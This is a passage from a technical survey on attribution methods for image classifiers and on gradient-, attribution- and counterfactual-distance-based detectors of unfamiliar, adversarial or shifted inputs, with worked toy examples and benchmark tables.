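Editing the images confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly lowered that classifier's "horse" score but barely changed the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

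Inspecting attribution maps one by one is too slow for large datasets, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped them automatically. Their method, SpRAy, computes maps for all images of a class and uses spectral clustering to sort them into groups of similar maps, which a person then inspects. For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups in the horse class: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment.

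SpRAy also revealed a fault in the deep network, which had learned to use padding to recognise aeroplanes. The network needed square images, so the software padded the borders of non-square ones, and the borders of aeroplane pictures were mostly plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this when they earlier inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand.

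These discoveries are compatible with the negative results of Adebayo and colleagues. The tags and the padding were visible, confined to part of the image, and present in the pictures the researchers examined. An engineer who had only images of untagged horses could not have discovered the tag cue, and a blurred background would not have shown up as a bright corner on an attribution map. Manual inspection missed the padding even though it was visible.

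The edits show what the trained classifiers relied on, and they are stronger evidence than the maps that prompted them. But they do not show that a Fisher vector classifier trained on untagged pictures would recognise horses better, because it might rely more heavily on the hurdles.

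## Attributions as a detector of unfamiliar or manipulated inputs

Lapuschkin and colleagues could confirm that a classifier relied on a source tag because they had already noticed the tag. A detector that checks whether each input's attribution differs from those of normal inputs doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular feature beforehand.

Attributions may be abnormal on OOD inputs because a classifier with a fixed list of classes assigns one of them even to an object that belongs to none. An attribution method then divides the credit for that choice among whatever parts of the picture happened to raise the score. *GAIA* (2023) illustrates this with a network trained on ImageNet. The network's attribution map is reasonable for an ImageNet photograph but meaningless for a nature photograph from iNaturalist whose subject is not among the network's classes.

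The toy classifier shows that this need not happen. Its gradient is $(3, 4)$ at every input, including the absurd $(200, 0)$, so the gradient can't be used to flag unusual inputs. Gradient-times-input gives $(600, 0)$ there, which is far outside the normal range, but so are the input and the score of 600. An attribution-based detector is therefore useful only if it catches inputs that a simpler check of the model's outputs or embeddings would miss.

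None of the detectors below changes the classifier's own answers.

### GradNorm and the size of the gradient

GradNorm is an early example, although it uses gradients with respect to the network's weights and so isn't an attribution method in the strict sense. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, start from the network's predicted probabilities and a uniform distribution $u$, which gives each of the $C$ classes the probability $1/C$. They measure the gap between the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The score is the size of this divergence's gradient with respect to the last layer's weights $W$:

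$$S(x) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial D_{KL}\big(u \,\Vert\, \mathrm{softmax}(f(x))\big)}{\partial W} \right\rVert_1,$$

where $f(x)$ contains the scores of all classes and the norm adds up absolute values. A high score counts as familiar. Huang and colleagues expected a familiar picture to produce a confident prediction, which is far from uniform and gives a large gradient.

They tested GradNorm on a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with OOD pictures from iNaturalist, two collections of scenes (SUN and Places) and a collection of textures. GradNorm had an average FPR95 of 54.7%, compared with 71.0% for the energy score, the best older detector they tested. The energy score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the class scores, so it is high when at least one class scores highly. GradNorm also had a higher AUROC, 86.3% compared with 82.7%. It worked less well on larger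 networks. Tripling the width of the same architecture raised its FPR95 from 55.8% to 66.2%.

The score has a simple form. If $h$ is the embedding and $p_j$ the predicted probability of class $j$, the derivative of the divergence with respect to the score of class $j$ is $p_j - 1/C$. The last layer multiplies the embedding by $W$, so the derivative with respect to the weight between feature $i$ and class $j$ is $h_i(p_j - 1/C)$. Adding up the absolute values gives

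$$S(x) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i|\Big)\Big(\sum_j \big|p_j - \tfrac{1}{C}\big|\Big).$$

This is the embedding's size multiplied by the prediction's distance from uniform. Huang and colleagues derived this product themselves and considered it a strength because it combines two sources of information. On ImageNet, the embedding term alone had an FPR95 of 71.0% and the output term alone 73.2%, both much worse than the product.

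Because the score is a product, the detector would also fail on unfamiliar inputs with large embeddings. If we treat the toy classifier's two features as its embedding, the cow on grass at $(2, 1)$ scores about 3 × 1 = 3. The misclassified cow at $(2, -2)$ also scores about 3, because its larger embedding offsets a less certain prediction. The input at $(200, 0)$ scores 200, so GradNorm would rate it far more familiar than any real cow. The detector works only where unfamiliar inputs tend to produce small embeddings or uncertain predictions, which seems common in trained image networks but is not guaranteed.

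### Do gradients add anything?

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* that, by the same formula, the score depends only on the embedding and the predicted probabilities, so it can be computed without a gradient, and other combinations of the two might work better. They compared GradNorm with several alternatives, including a new gradient score of their own, ExGrad, which averages the size of the gradient over the labels that the model considers likely. The table gives average AUROC in per cent, first over six pairings of three small datasets (MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10) and then over the same four OOD collections for ImageNet.

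| Score | Uses gradients | Small datasets | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of prediction from uniform | No | 93.5 | 81.6 |
| Embedding size × energy score | No | 89.6 | 87.9 |
| GradNorm | Yes | 90.6 | 86.4 |
| ExGrad | Yes | 92.5 | 69.4 |

On the small datasets, half of GradNorm's formula used alone did better than the full formula. On ImageNet the size of the embedding did help, but multiplying it by the energy score beat GradNorm on all four OOD collections. Igoe and colleagues tried other ways of measuring the embedding's size, and the best one raised the ImageNet average to 91.7%. They warn that this comparison isn't fair, because they chose the measure using the test data.

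The decomposition holds only for the last layer. Gradients in earlier layers could contain more information, but including them generally didn't help GradNorm. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, using the gradients of all parameters raised FPR95 on ImageNet from 54.7% to 69.4%.

Igoe and colleagues also found evidence against a popular explanation of why gradients should reveal unfamiliar inputs, which is that such inputs produce large gradients because the network would have to learn new features to handle them. They designed a score that measures how strongly the weights would have to change to fit the new input together with one training example from each class. If missing features were responsible, the gradients of the whole network should have been more informative than those of the last layer, since most of the network extracts features. Instead, the average AUROC was 78.7% for the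 whole network and 92.5% for the last layer alone.

These results count against particular scores, and Igoe and colleagues accept that gradients may contain useful information that nobody had yet exploited. GradNorm reduces a large gradient to a single number and discards its direction. *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) instead compresses the gradient to a few dimensions, and in its plots the gradients of in-distribution inputs form clusters separate from those of OOD inputs. The obvious control is to test whether the embeddings alone form equally good clusters.

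### GAIA: abnormal gradients on feature maps

GAIA is closer to an attribution method, because it uses the gradient of a class score with respect to the network's internal features. A convolutional network represents an image as a stack of feature maps at each layer. Let $A^{kl}$ be map $k$ at layer $l$, with $W \times H$ positions. *GAIA* describes two abnormalities in the gradients with respect to these maps, each of which gives a separate detector.

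The "zero-deflation" abnormality concerns the number of gradients that are exactly zero. A zero means that a small change at that position would not affect the predicted class's score $S_c$. The developers of GAIA observed many zeros on familiar images and far fewer on OOD images, especially in deeper layers. Their detector GAIA-Z therefore measures the share of positions with a non-zero gradient:

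$$\epsilon^{kl}_Z = \frac{1}{WH}\,\Big|\Big\{(i,j) : \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^{kl}_{ij}} \neq 0\Big\}\Big|.$$

It combines the shares from all maps and layers into one score, the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$\Delta(x) = \sqrt{\sum_{l}\sum_{k}\big(\epsilon^{kl}\big)^2}.$$

An input whose score exceeds the threshold counts as OOD. Suppose a network had only two maps with four positions each. A familiar image with one non-zero gradient on the first map and two on the second would have shares of 0.25 and 0.5, giving a score of 0.56. An OOD image with three non-zero gradients on the first map and four on the second would score 1.25.

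GAIA-A uses the channel-wise average abnormality. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its average gradient, and these averages take more extreme values on OOD inputs. GAIA-A splits the gradient at the network's last feature map, $A_{\text{last}}$. The inner part is the gradient of the last map with respect to the earlier map $A^{kl}$, and the output part is the gradient of $\sum_c \log p_c$, the summed log-probabilities of all classes, with respect to the last map. With a bar for the average over positions, the abnormality of a map is

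$$\epsilon^{kl}_A = \frac{\big|\,\overline{\nabla A^{kl}}\,\big|}{\big|\,\overline{\nabla A_{\text{last}}}\,\big|^{1/2}},$$

and the detector combines the maps in the same way as GAIA-Z. The division makes sense because the two parts behave in opposite ways. The inner part tends to be larger for OOD inputs and the output part larger for familiar ones.

Both detectors work on an existing network and need no training data or examples of OOD inputs. The table shows average FPR95 in per cent. The GAIA experiments used two architectures for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the same network as Huang and colleagues for ImageNet.

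| In-distribution data and network | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A | GradNorm | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 3.3 | 12.7 | 64.3 | 26.4 (ASH) |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet40 | 18.0 | 18.8 | 74.9 | 37.1 (ODIN) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet34 | 29.1 | 69.0 | 86.3 | 74.5 (ReAct) |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet40 | 38.6 | 36.3 | 85.9 | 66.1 (KNN) |
| ImageNet, ResNetv2-101 | 52.9 | 37.4 | 54.7 | 32.2 (ASH) |

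ASH, ReAct, KNN and ODIN detect unfamiliar inputs without using attributions. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer, ReAct caps unusually large ones, KNN measures the distance to the nearest training embeddings, and ODIN adjusts the input slightly before taking the highest probability.

GAIA's average gains on the small datasets are large, but they don't hold in every case. With CIFAR-100 and WideResNet40, GAIA-Z accepted 87.1% of TinyImageNet pictures as normal, compared with 76.9% for simply thresholding the highest predicted probability. TinyImageNet pictures look more like CIFAR pictures than house numbers or textures do, so GAIA-Z may partly measure how different an image looks overall. On ImageNet, ASH did better than either version of GAIA, although GAIA's developers point out that ASH needs careful tuning. GAIA avoids most tuning but still requires choosing the layers.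 On ImageNet it used only the last of four blocks, and using all four would have raised GAIA-A's FPR95 from 37.4% to 42.4%.

GAIA's theoretical argument expands the class score as a Taylor series and shows that a feature receives no credit if its partial derivative is zero throughout. This links zeros to attributions, but it doesn't explain why OOD inputs should have fewer zeros. GAIA-Z also has the weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues identified in plain gradients.

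Does GAIA use information that the outputs and embeddings lack? The output part of GAIA-A probably doesn't. The derivative of $\sum_c \log p_c$ with respect to the score of class $j$ is $1 - Cp_j$, the same quantity as in GradNorm apart from a constant factor. If only pooling and a linear layer follow the last map, the denominator therefore depends on the input only through the predicted probabilities. The inner part does go beyond the predictions, since it depends on which units in the intervening layers are active. An ablation on ImageNet suggests that it matters:

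| Version of GAIA-A | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Output part only | 67.0 | 84.5 |
| Inner part only | 56.7 | 84.6 |
| Both, combined by division | 37.4 | 91.9 |

Still, the gradient-free score that Igoe and colleagues tuned on the test data reached an average AUROC of 91.7% on the same network and OOD collections, close to GAIA-A's 91.9%. *GAIA* compares its detectors with ExGrad but not with this score. A convincing test would tune the gradient-free score on separate data and check whether simple counts of active units in the same layers do as well as the gradients.

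GAIA's results also come from convolutional networks, and its developers report poorer performance on vision transformers, which many image systems now use. The table compares GAIA with detectors published up to 2023, so it doesn't show how GAIA would rank against newer ones.

### LINe: choosing neurons by their contribution

Ahn, Park and Kim (2023), in *LINe*, use attributions to decide which parts of the network should count towards the OOD score. They observed that most neurons in the layer before the output were active for ImageNet pictures, while fewer were active for textures or nature photographs. (It is unclear how this fits with GAIA's observation. A silent unit usually passes back no gradient, so fewer active units should mean more zeros. The two teams may simply have been looking at different layers and networks.)

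LINe computes its score in these steps:

1. For each training image of class $l$, estimate the contribution of neuron $i$ as the change in the class score when its activation $a_i$ becomes zero, $|a_i\,\partial f_l/\partial a_i|$.
2. Average the contributions over all images of the class, and keep the $k$ neurons with the highest averages. Select the most important weights for the class in a similar way.
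3. For a new input, find the predicted class and ignore all neurons and weights that are not on that class's list.
4. Cap the remaining activations at a threshold $\delta$, recompute the class scores, and add up their exponentials. A low total means OOD.

The cap makes the score behave more like a count of active neurons. Suppose one input activates a single relevant neuron at 12, and another activates six at 2 each. With weights of 1, both inputs would contribute 12 to the class score. After capping activations at 1, they contribute 1 and 6, so the first input now looks unfamiliar.

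On CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet, LINe had an average FPR95 of 14.7%, compared with 16.5% for ReAct combined with DICE, which keeps only the most important weights. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, at 35.7% against 49.6%. Both methods cap activations and discard weights, but LINe also discards neurons separately for each class, so the difference does not isolate the effect of the attribution.

Ahn and colleagues use the term "Shapley values" loosely for the contributions. Shapley values average over every order in which the neurons could be added, but their estimate considers only the removal of one neuron from the full set. Because the last layer is linear, the estimate reduces to the neuron's activation multiplied by the size of its weight. This is a sensible measure of importance, but computing it doesn't require an elaborate attribution method.

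*Classifier-head Informed Feature Masking and Prototype-based Logit Smoothing for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) chooses the neurons for each class using only the last layer's weights, not training data. It reports better results than LINe on standard benchmarks. It also smooths the class scores, which may explain some of the gain, but the result casts doubt on whether LINe's performance depends on its attributions.

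### Gradients from labels the network has never seen

Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ask how much a network would have to change to accept a label it never met in training. Their "confounding label" assigns the input to every class at once. With $N$ classes and predicted probabilities $\hat{y}_i$, the loss is

$$J = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \hat{y}_i .$$

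They compute the gradient of this loss for each set of parameters in the network, such as the weights of one layer, and record its squared length, which gives each input a list of numbers, one per parameter set. A small two-layer neural network then learns to tell the lists of normal inputs from those of anomalous ones.

Lee and colleagues expected anomalous inputs to need larger changes and so produce larger gradients, whereas Huang and colleagues expected the opposite for GradNorm. Both predictions can hold because the methods use different losses and layers. In any case, the trained detector could learn either pattern.

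The detector seems to work well on OOD inputs. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it reached an AUROC of 99.8% on house numbers from SVHN, compared with 97.1% for the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an input's embeddings lie from the average of each class. On TinyImageNet it reached 96.9%, below the Mahalanobis method's 99.7%. Lee and colleagues found that detection gets harder as the OOD pictures become more similar to the training data, and the GAIA results also suggest this.

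These figures are seriously limited because the detector learned from labelled examples of anomalous inputs, with 40% of the images used for training, 40% for validation and only 20% for testing. In use, nobody knows in advance what unfamiliar inputs will look like. Huang and colleagues made this criticism of an earlier detector by Lee and AlRegib, and retrained it with random noise in place of real OOD images. GradNorm's FPR95 was then 15.5 percentage points lower than the retrained detector's. In a similar comparison on ImageNet, *GAIA* reports an average AUROC of 78.3% for the earlier detector and 91.9% for GAIA-A.

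### Adversarial examples and attackers who know the detector

An adversarial example can look normal to a person and receive a confident prediction, so detectors that rely on uncertain predictions tend to miss it. The same detector from Lee and colleagues did much better. They attacked a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 in six ways and obtained these AUROC values, in per cent:

| Attack | Highest probability | Local dimensionality | Mahalanobis | Confounding label |
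|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 51.2 | 90.1 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| BIM | 49.9 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 96.2 |
| C&W | 53.4 | 76.5 | 92.8 | 97.1 |
| PGD | 50.0 | 67.5 | 76.0 | 95.8 |
| Iterative least-likely class | 60.4 | 85.2 | 92.1 | 98.2 |
| Semantic | 52.3 | 86.3 | 84.4 | 90.2 |

FGSM takes a single step in the direction that increases the model's loss, while BIM and PGD take many smaller steps. C&W searches for a very small change that causes a misclassification. The least-likely-class attack pushes the input towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The semantic attack uses photographic negatives, so its changes are not small. The local dimensionality method describes how an input's neighbours are distributed around it in the network's internal features.

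For detecting attacks, the highest predicted probability was hardly better than guessing, so the gradients contain information that this simple measure of confidence misses. The gradients may not contain more information than the embeddings do. Lee and colleagues plotted the sizes of gradients and activations layer by layer and found that the gradients separated attacked images from originals more clearly. But they did not report training the same small detector on activations and predicted probabilities, which would be a direct test.

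A further problem is that the attacks in the table targeted the classifier and took no account of the detector. Researchers have broken many detectors of adversarial examples, including some that looked strong on standard attacks, by designing attacks with the detector in mind. If $s(x)$ is the detector's anomaly score and $L$ the classifier's loss, an attacker can look for a change $\delta$ that solves

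$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon}\; L\big(f(x+\delta), y\big) - \lambda\, s(x+\delta),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the size limit and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. There is no general reason why an attribution should resist this. Gan and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, changed an attribution map with imperceptible noise while leaving the prediction alone, so an attacker may also be able to change the prediction while keeping the attribution normal.

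Evaluators should therefore assume that the attacker knows both the classifier and the detector, and optimise the attack against both at once. They should report the share of inputs that fool the classifier and also pass the detector at a fixed false-alarm rate, because AUROC averages over thresholds that may never be used. If the detector learns from examples of attacks, they should keep some attacks for the test only. They also need to check that a failed attack reflects real resistance. GAIA-Z, for instance, counts zeros, which gives an attacker no useful gradient to follow, but a smooth approximation of the count would.

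### Drift in a whole batch

A lender may be less worried about one strange application than about whether this year's applicants as a group differ from those in its model's training data. The group can differ even if every application looks ordinary. The correct labels often arrive late or not at all, so the lender can't simply measure accuracy to find out.

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, compare the attributions of old and new data with the help of a second classifier:

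1. Compute Shapley values for held-out data from the original source and for the new batch, using the deployed model.
2. Label the old attributions 0 and the new ones 1.
3. Train a simple linear classifier to predict these labels from the attributions alone.
4. Measure its AUROC on attributions it has not seen. A value near 50% means that the model treats the new batch like the old data, and a clearly higher value means a shift.

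The coefficients of the linear classifier then show which features are responsible. In the toy example, with both features averaging zero in training, cows on grass at $(2, 1)$ have Shapley values of $(6, 4)$ and cows on sand at $(2, -2)$ have $(6, -8)$. The detector could separate the two groups perfectly by their second Shapley value, which would identify the background as the feature responsible. For the repaired classifier $s = 3x_1$, both groups have $(6, 0)$, so the detector raises no alarm. This is correct because changing the background no longer affects the classifier.

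Mougan and colleagues give three artificial cases in which common tests fail. In one, the model predicts the product of two features, which are independent in the old data and have a correlation of 0.2 in the new data. Each feature's own distribution stays the same, so testing the features one at a time showed no significant change in 50,000 samples (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60). The same kind of test on the Shapley values gave p-values below $10^{-147}$.

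In another case, the model predicts $x_1 + x_2$. In the old data, $x_1$ lies between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2, and in the new data the ranges are swapped. The predictions have the same distribution in both, so a test of the predictions misses the shift, but the Shapley values of both features change. In the remaining case, a feature unrelated to the target shifts by one unit, and a test of the inputs raises a false alarm although the model's predictions and attributions stay the same.

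A perfect test of the inputs' joint distribution would detect every shift that this method detects, because the model and the attribution method are fixed and the attributions therefore depend only on the inputs. Real tests are imperfect, though, and applying them to attributions focuses them on changes that matter to the model. The advantage over testing predictions is clearer, because Shapley values add up to the prediction minus a constant, so any change in the distribution of predictions also changes the distribution of attributions. The second example shows that the attributions can also change when the distribution of predictions doesn't.

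Mougan and colleagues also tried the method on US census data. They trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes, and applied it to 2018 data from other states and Puerto Rico. California in 2018 looked most like the original data and Puerto Rico least, with citizenship status as the most important difference. The ranking is plausible, but it doesn't include an estimate of how many more errors to expect in Puerto Rico.

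A shift in attributions is not always harmful, and the detector can also miss harmful changes. For example, if employers began to let people with long commutes work from home, the correct answers for the same inputs might change. The model would process those inputs exactly as before, so the detector would not report a shift. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that no method can detect such a concept shift without new labels. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) addresses that case by tracing a model's loss of performance to a small set of features whose relation to the label has changed. Both methods are for tabular data, and Mougan and colleagues leave open whether explanation shift would be useful for images or text.

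## Counterfactual distance as a score for unfamiliar inputs

GAIA and the other detectors above examine how a network arrives at its answer. Another approach is to measure how easily the answer would change. A network trained on cows and camels has usually learned to separate them clearly, so a photograph of an ordinary cow should need a large change before the answer becomes "camel". A photograph of a teapot matches neither class well, and a small change may be enough to switch the answer. If this holds in general, the distance to the decision boundary can serve as an OOD score, with inputs close to the boundary treated as unfamiliar.

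Counterfactual distance could plausibly identify unfamiliar inputs, but it isn't guaranteed to. Training shapes the decision boundary mainly where there are training examples, so an unfamiliar input may be close to the boundary or far from it. Familiar inputs can also be close to it, and *BOOD* (2025) uses the in-distribution examples nearest to a boundary as starting points for artificial out-of-distribution examples. It estimates their distance by counting the steps an adversarial attack needs to change the model's answer.

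### The distance to a linear boundary

For a linear classifier with the score $s = w \cdot x + b$, the boundary is the set of points where $s = 0$, and the vector $w$ is perpendicular to it. The shortest way to the boundary is therefore to move along $w$, to a point $x' = x - t\,w$. Setting the score at $x'$ to zero gives $t = (w \cdot x + b)/\lVert w \rVert^2$. The length of the move is $|t|\,\lVert w \rVert$, so the distance is

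$$d(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

For the toy classifier, $w = (3, 4)$, $b = 0$ and $\lVert w \rVert = 5$. The cow on grass at $(2, 1)$ has a score of 10, so its distance to the boundary is 2. The nearest boundary point is $(0.8, -0.6)$, as in the first section. The cow on sand at $(2, -1)$ is only 0.4 from the boundary.

The raw distance is a flawed score because multiplying an input by ten also multiplies its distance by ten. An input at $(20, 10)$, far from any real picture, would score as ten times as familiar as the ordinary cow. One remedy is to divide the raw distance by the input's distance from the average training example. The table shows the results for a training mean of $(0, 0)$.

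| Input | Distance to boundary | Distance to mean | Normalised distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, 1)$, cow on grass | 2.0 | 2.24 | 0.89 |
| $(2, -1)$, cow on sand, correct | 0.4 | 2.24 | 0.18 |
| $(2, -2)$, cow on sand, misclassified | 0.4 | 2.83 | 0.14 |
| $(20, 10)$, remote | 20.0 | 22.36 | 0.89 |
| $(200, 0)$, remote | 120.0 | 200.00 | 0.60 |

After normalising, the remote input at $(20, 10)$ no longer scores higher than the ordinary cow but the same, so any threshold that rejects one also rejects the other. In this example the normalised distance is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the input and $w$, so the input's length has no effect. The score flags both cows on sand, although the classifier gets one of them right.

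Repairing the classifier makes the problem with remote inputs worse. With $s = 3x_1$, the input at $(200, 0)$ has a normalised distance of 1, the highest possible value.

### fDBD: boundary distance in a deep network

The boundary of a deep network is curved in pixel space, and there is no formula for the distance to it. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, avoid this difficulty by measuring distances between embeddings. The last layer is linear, so it gives class $c$ the score $w_c \cdot z + b_c$ for an embedding $z$. If the network predicts class $k$, then class $c$ overtakes it where the two scores are equal, and the distance to that point follows from the linear formula:

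$$\tilde{D}(z, c) = \frac{|(w_k - w_c)\cdot z + (b_k - b_c)|}{\lVert w_k - w_c \rVert_2}.$$

This formula can underestimate the true distance to class $c$, because a third class may already score higher than both $c$ and the predicted class at the point where $c$ overtakes the predicted class. Suppose the embedding is a single number, currently 0, and the class scores are 6 for "cow", $3z$ for "horse" and $4z - 6$ for "camel". Camel overtakes cow at $z = 3$, so the formula gives a distance of 3. But horse already scores higher than both there, and the model predicts "camel" only beyond $z = 6$. The formula is exact for the nearest class, here horse at $z = 2$, because no other class overtakes the predicted one sooner.

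Liu and Qin checked the formula against a C&W attack on the embedding. The formula gives a lower bound on the true distance, and the attack gives an upper bound because it finds a point that the network assigns to the other class. The two distances differed by less than 1.5%. The attack took 992 milliseconds per image and class. The formula added no measurable time to the 0.53 milliseconds the network needed per image.

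Their detector, fDBD, averages the distances to all classes other than the predicted one and divides by the distance to the mean training embedding $\mu$:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c \neq k} \frac{\tilde{D}(z, c)}{\lVert z - \mu \rVert_2},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. An input with a low score counts as OOD.

Liu and Qin introduced the division because boundary distances grew with distance from the mean for both familiar and unfamiliar images. An unfamiliar image far from the mean could therefore have a boundary distance similar to that of a familiar image near the mean. The averages below are for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with unfamiliar images from iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. The energy score figures come from earlier work on the same benchmark.

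| Score | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary distance, not normalised | 86.5 | 59.9 |
| Distance to training mean alone | 51.8 | 98.4 |
| fDBD | 89.3 | 51.2 |
| Energy score | 86.2 | 58.4 |

Without normalisation, boundary distance did about as well as the energy score, which uses only the network's outputs. This is to be expected if the differences between weight vectors all have about the same length, because the average distance is then proportional to the gap between the predicted class's score and the average of the others, which also depends only on the outputs. fDBD's advantage on ImageNet thus came from combining an output measure with the embedding's position. GradNorm makes a similar combination, but multiplies by the embedding's size. Normalising the energy score in the same way as fDBD would show whether the boundary contributes anything of its own.

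Two further results support the same conclusion. Averaging the distance over all classes worked better than using only the nearest boundary, even though the original intuition was about inputs that a small change could move into another class. When Liu and Qin rescaled the embeddings with a method called Scale before scoring, fDBD's FPR95 on ImageNet fell to 20.9%, but the energy score did slightly better with the same rescaling, at 20.0%.

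They also argue theoretically that, among embeddings at the same distance from the overall mean, familiar ones are further from the boundary on average. The argument assumes that the embeddings of each class form a round Gaussian cloud, that the centres of these clouds are arranged symmetrically around the mean, and that OOD embeddings lie more than two standard deviations from every centre. The proof fixes the distance from the mean and shows that the boundary gets closer as an embedding's direction turns away from its class centre. It does not cover an embedding that has a typical direction but lies much too far out, like the input at $(20, 10)$.

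### One counterfactual for each class

Stoica and colleagues replace the formula with a search for actual counterfactuals. Their detector works as follows:

1. Compute the input's embedding $z$ and its predicted class.
2. For every other class $y$, search for a counterfactual embedding $CF(z, y)$ that the network assigns to $y$.
3. Measure the Euclidean distance from $z$ to each counterfactual and take the average.
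4. Divide by the distance from $z$ to the mean training embedding. A low result counts as OOD.

They first defined the score on the input itself, but searching over pixels is slow. Defining it on the embedding instead made the search faster, and they report that it also separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs better. All their benchmark results use embeddings.

The detector can use any counterfactual search method and was tested with two. NNCE (the nearest-neighbour counterfactual explainer) uses the closest training example of the other class as the counterfactual. NICE (nearest instance counterfactual explanations) starts from the original input and copies feature values from that training example until the model's prediction changes. Because NICE can leave some features unchanged, its counterfactual is usually closer to the input.

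Suppose the toy classifier had only two training examples, a cow at $(2, 1)$ and a camel at $(-2, -1)$. For a new cow at $(2, 1)$, NNCE returns the camel, at a distance of 4.47. NICE first tries copying only the background, which gives $(2, -1)$, and the classifier still labels this a cow. Copying only the shape gives $(-2, 1)$, which the classifier labels a camel, at a distance of 4, although the boundary is only 2 away.

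### Results on three benchmarks

Stoica and colleagues tested the detector on ResNet-18 networks from OpenOOD, a public benchmark, and averaged the results over three training runs. They used four OOD collections for each dataset. The table shows average FPR95 in per cent. ViM, one of the competing methods, combines the energy score with the part of an embedding that lies outside the main directions of the training data.

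| In-distribution data | Highest probability | KNN | ViM | fDBD | NICE | NNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 31.54 | 24.07 | 25.68 | 23.81 | 25.80 | 29.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.98 | 53.33 | 50.45 | 51.42 | 22.30 | 13.79 |
| ImageNet-200 | 45.28 | 38.95 | 38.14 | 35.01 | not tested | 33.55 |

On CIFAR-10, counterfactual distance did not beat the best existing detectors on FPR95. The average hides large differences between the OOD collections. With NICE, the detector accepted only 5.69% of the house numbers from SVHN, compared with 22.50% for fDBD, but it accepted 48.57% of the Places365 scenes, compared with 29.16%. NICE did have the highest average AUROC, at 93.50%, narrowly ahead of ViM's 93.36% and fDBD's 93.16%. (The published average for KNN is 89.24%, but its four values average 93.07%, so KNN was a closer rival than the table suggests.)

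The CIFAR-100 result is far more striking. NNCE reduced FPR95 from the 50.45% of the best rival to 13.79%, and it beat all eight rivals on all four OOD collections. On house numbers it accepted 0.04%, while the best rival, ViM, accepted 46.37%. (The accompanying text gives 19.01% for ViM, which is its CIFAR-10 result.)

ImageNet-200, a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes, looks like another win for NNCE, but the lead depends on one collection.

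| OOD collection | FPR95, fDBD | FPR95, NNCE | AUROC, fDBD | AUROC, NNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 66.66 | 73.61 | 80.49 | 80.60 |
| iNaturalist | 16.55 | 23.55 | 95.66 | 96.32 |
| Textures | 29.61 | 35.48 | 92.95 | 93.65 |
| OpenImage-O | 27.20 | 1.55 | 91.73 | 99.63 |

Without OpenImage-O, average FPR95 is 44.2% for NNCE and 37.6% for fDBD. NNCE still has a slightly higher AUROC, 90.2% against 89.7%, so it ranks pairs of images a little better overall but lets more OOD images through at the usual threshold. It isn't clear why OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs, is so much easier for NNCE than nature photographs or textures. The result is so far out of line that it's worth checking whether both sets of images were prepared the same way.

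The search also takes time. On CIFAR-100, computing an NNCE score took 8.74 milliseconds per image on a 28-core processor. Limiting the search to the 25 most probable other classes reduced this to 2.24 milliseconds and raised FPR95 only to 14.93%. Stoica and colleagues compare the 8.74 milliseconds with the 0.53 milliseconds reported for fDBD, but the fDBD figure is for CIFAR-10 on a graphics card and includes running the network.

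### Is the distance more precise?

Stoica and colleagues attribute the gains to measuring distance more precisely than fDBD's approximation does. This explanation is hard to accept for the searches they used. In the embedding space, fDBD's formula is exact for the nearest class and was within 1.5% of the true distance in Liu and Qin's test. An NNCE counterfactual is a training example, which normally lies well inside the other class's region, so the distance to it overestimates the distance to the boundary by an unknown amount. Stoica and colleagues concede that nearest neighbours give a coarser distance to the boundary, and they expect a more precise search to improve the results.

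A coarse estimate of the boundary distance can still be a good OOD score if it measures something else useful. The next table compares the two distances for the toy classifier, again with one training cow at $(2, 1)$ and one training camel at $(-2, -1)$. Both columns are divided by the distance to the mean.

| Input | To the boundary | To the other class's training example |
|---|---|---|
| $(2, 1)$, cow on grass | 0.89 | 2.00 |
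| $(2, -1)$, cow on sand, correct | 0.18 | 1.79 |
| $(2, -2)$, cow on sand, misclassified | 0.14 | 1.06 |
| $(20, 10)$, remote | 0.89 | 1.10 |
| $(200, 0)$, remote | 0.60 | 1.01 |

With a threshold of 1.5, the NNCE score flags the misclassified cow and both remote inputs, and accepts the two cows that the classifier gets right. No threshold on the boundary distance can do this. The NNCE score flags remote inputs because they are about as far from every training example as from the mean, so the ratio approaches 1. Near the mean, however, the divisor is tiny, which inflates the score. An input at $(0.1, 0)$, which barely resembles a cow or a camel, scores 23 and would count as extremely familiar.

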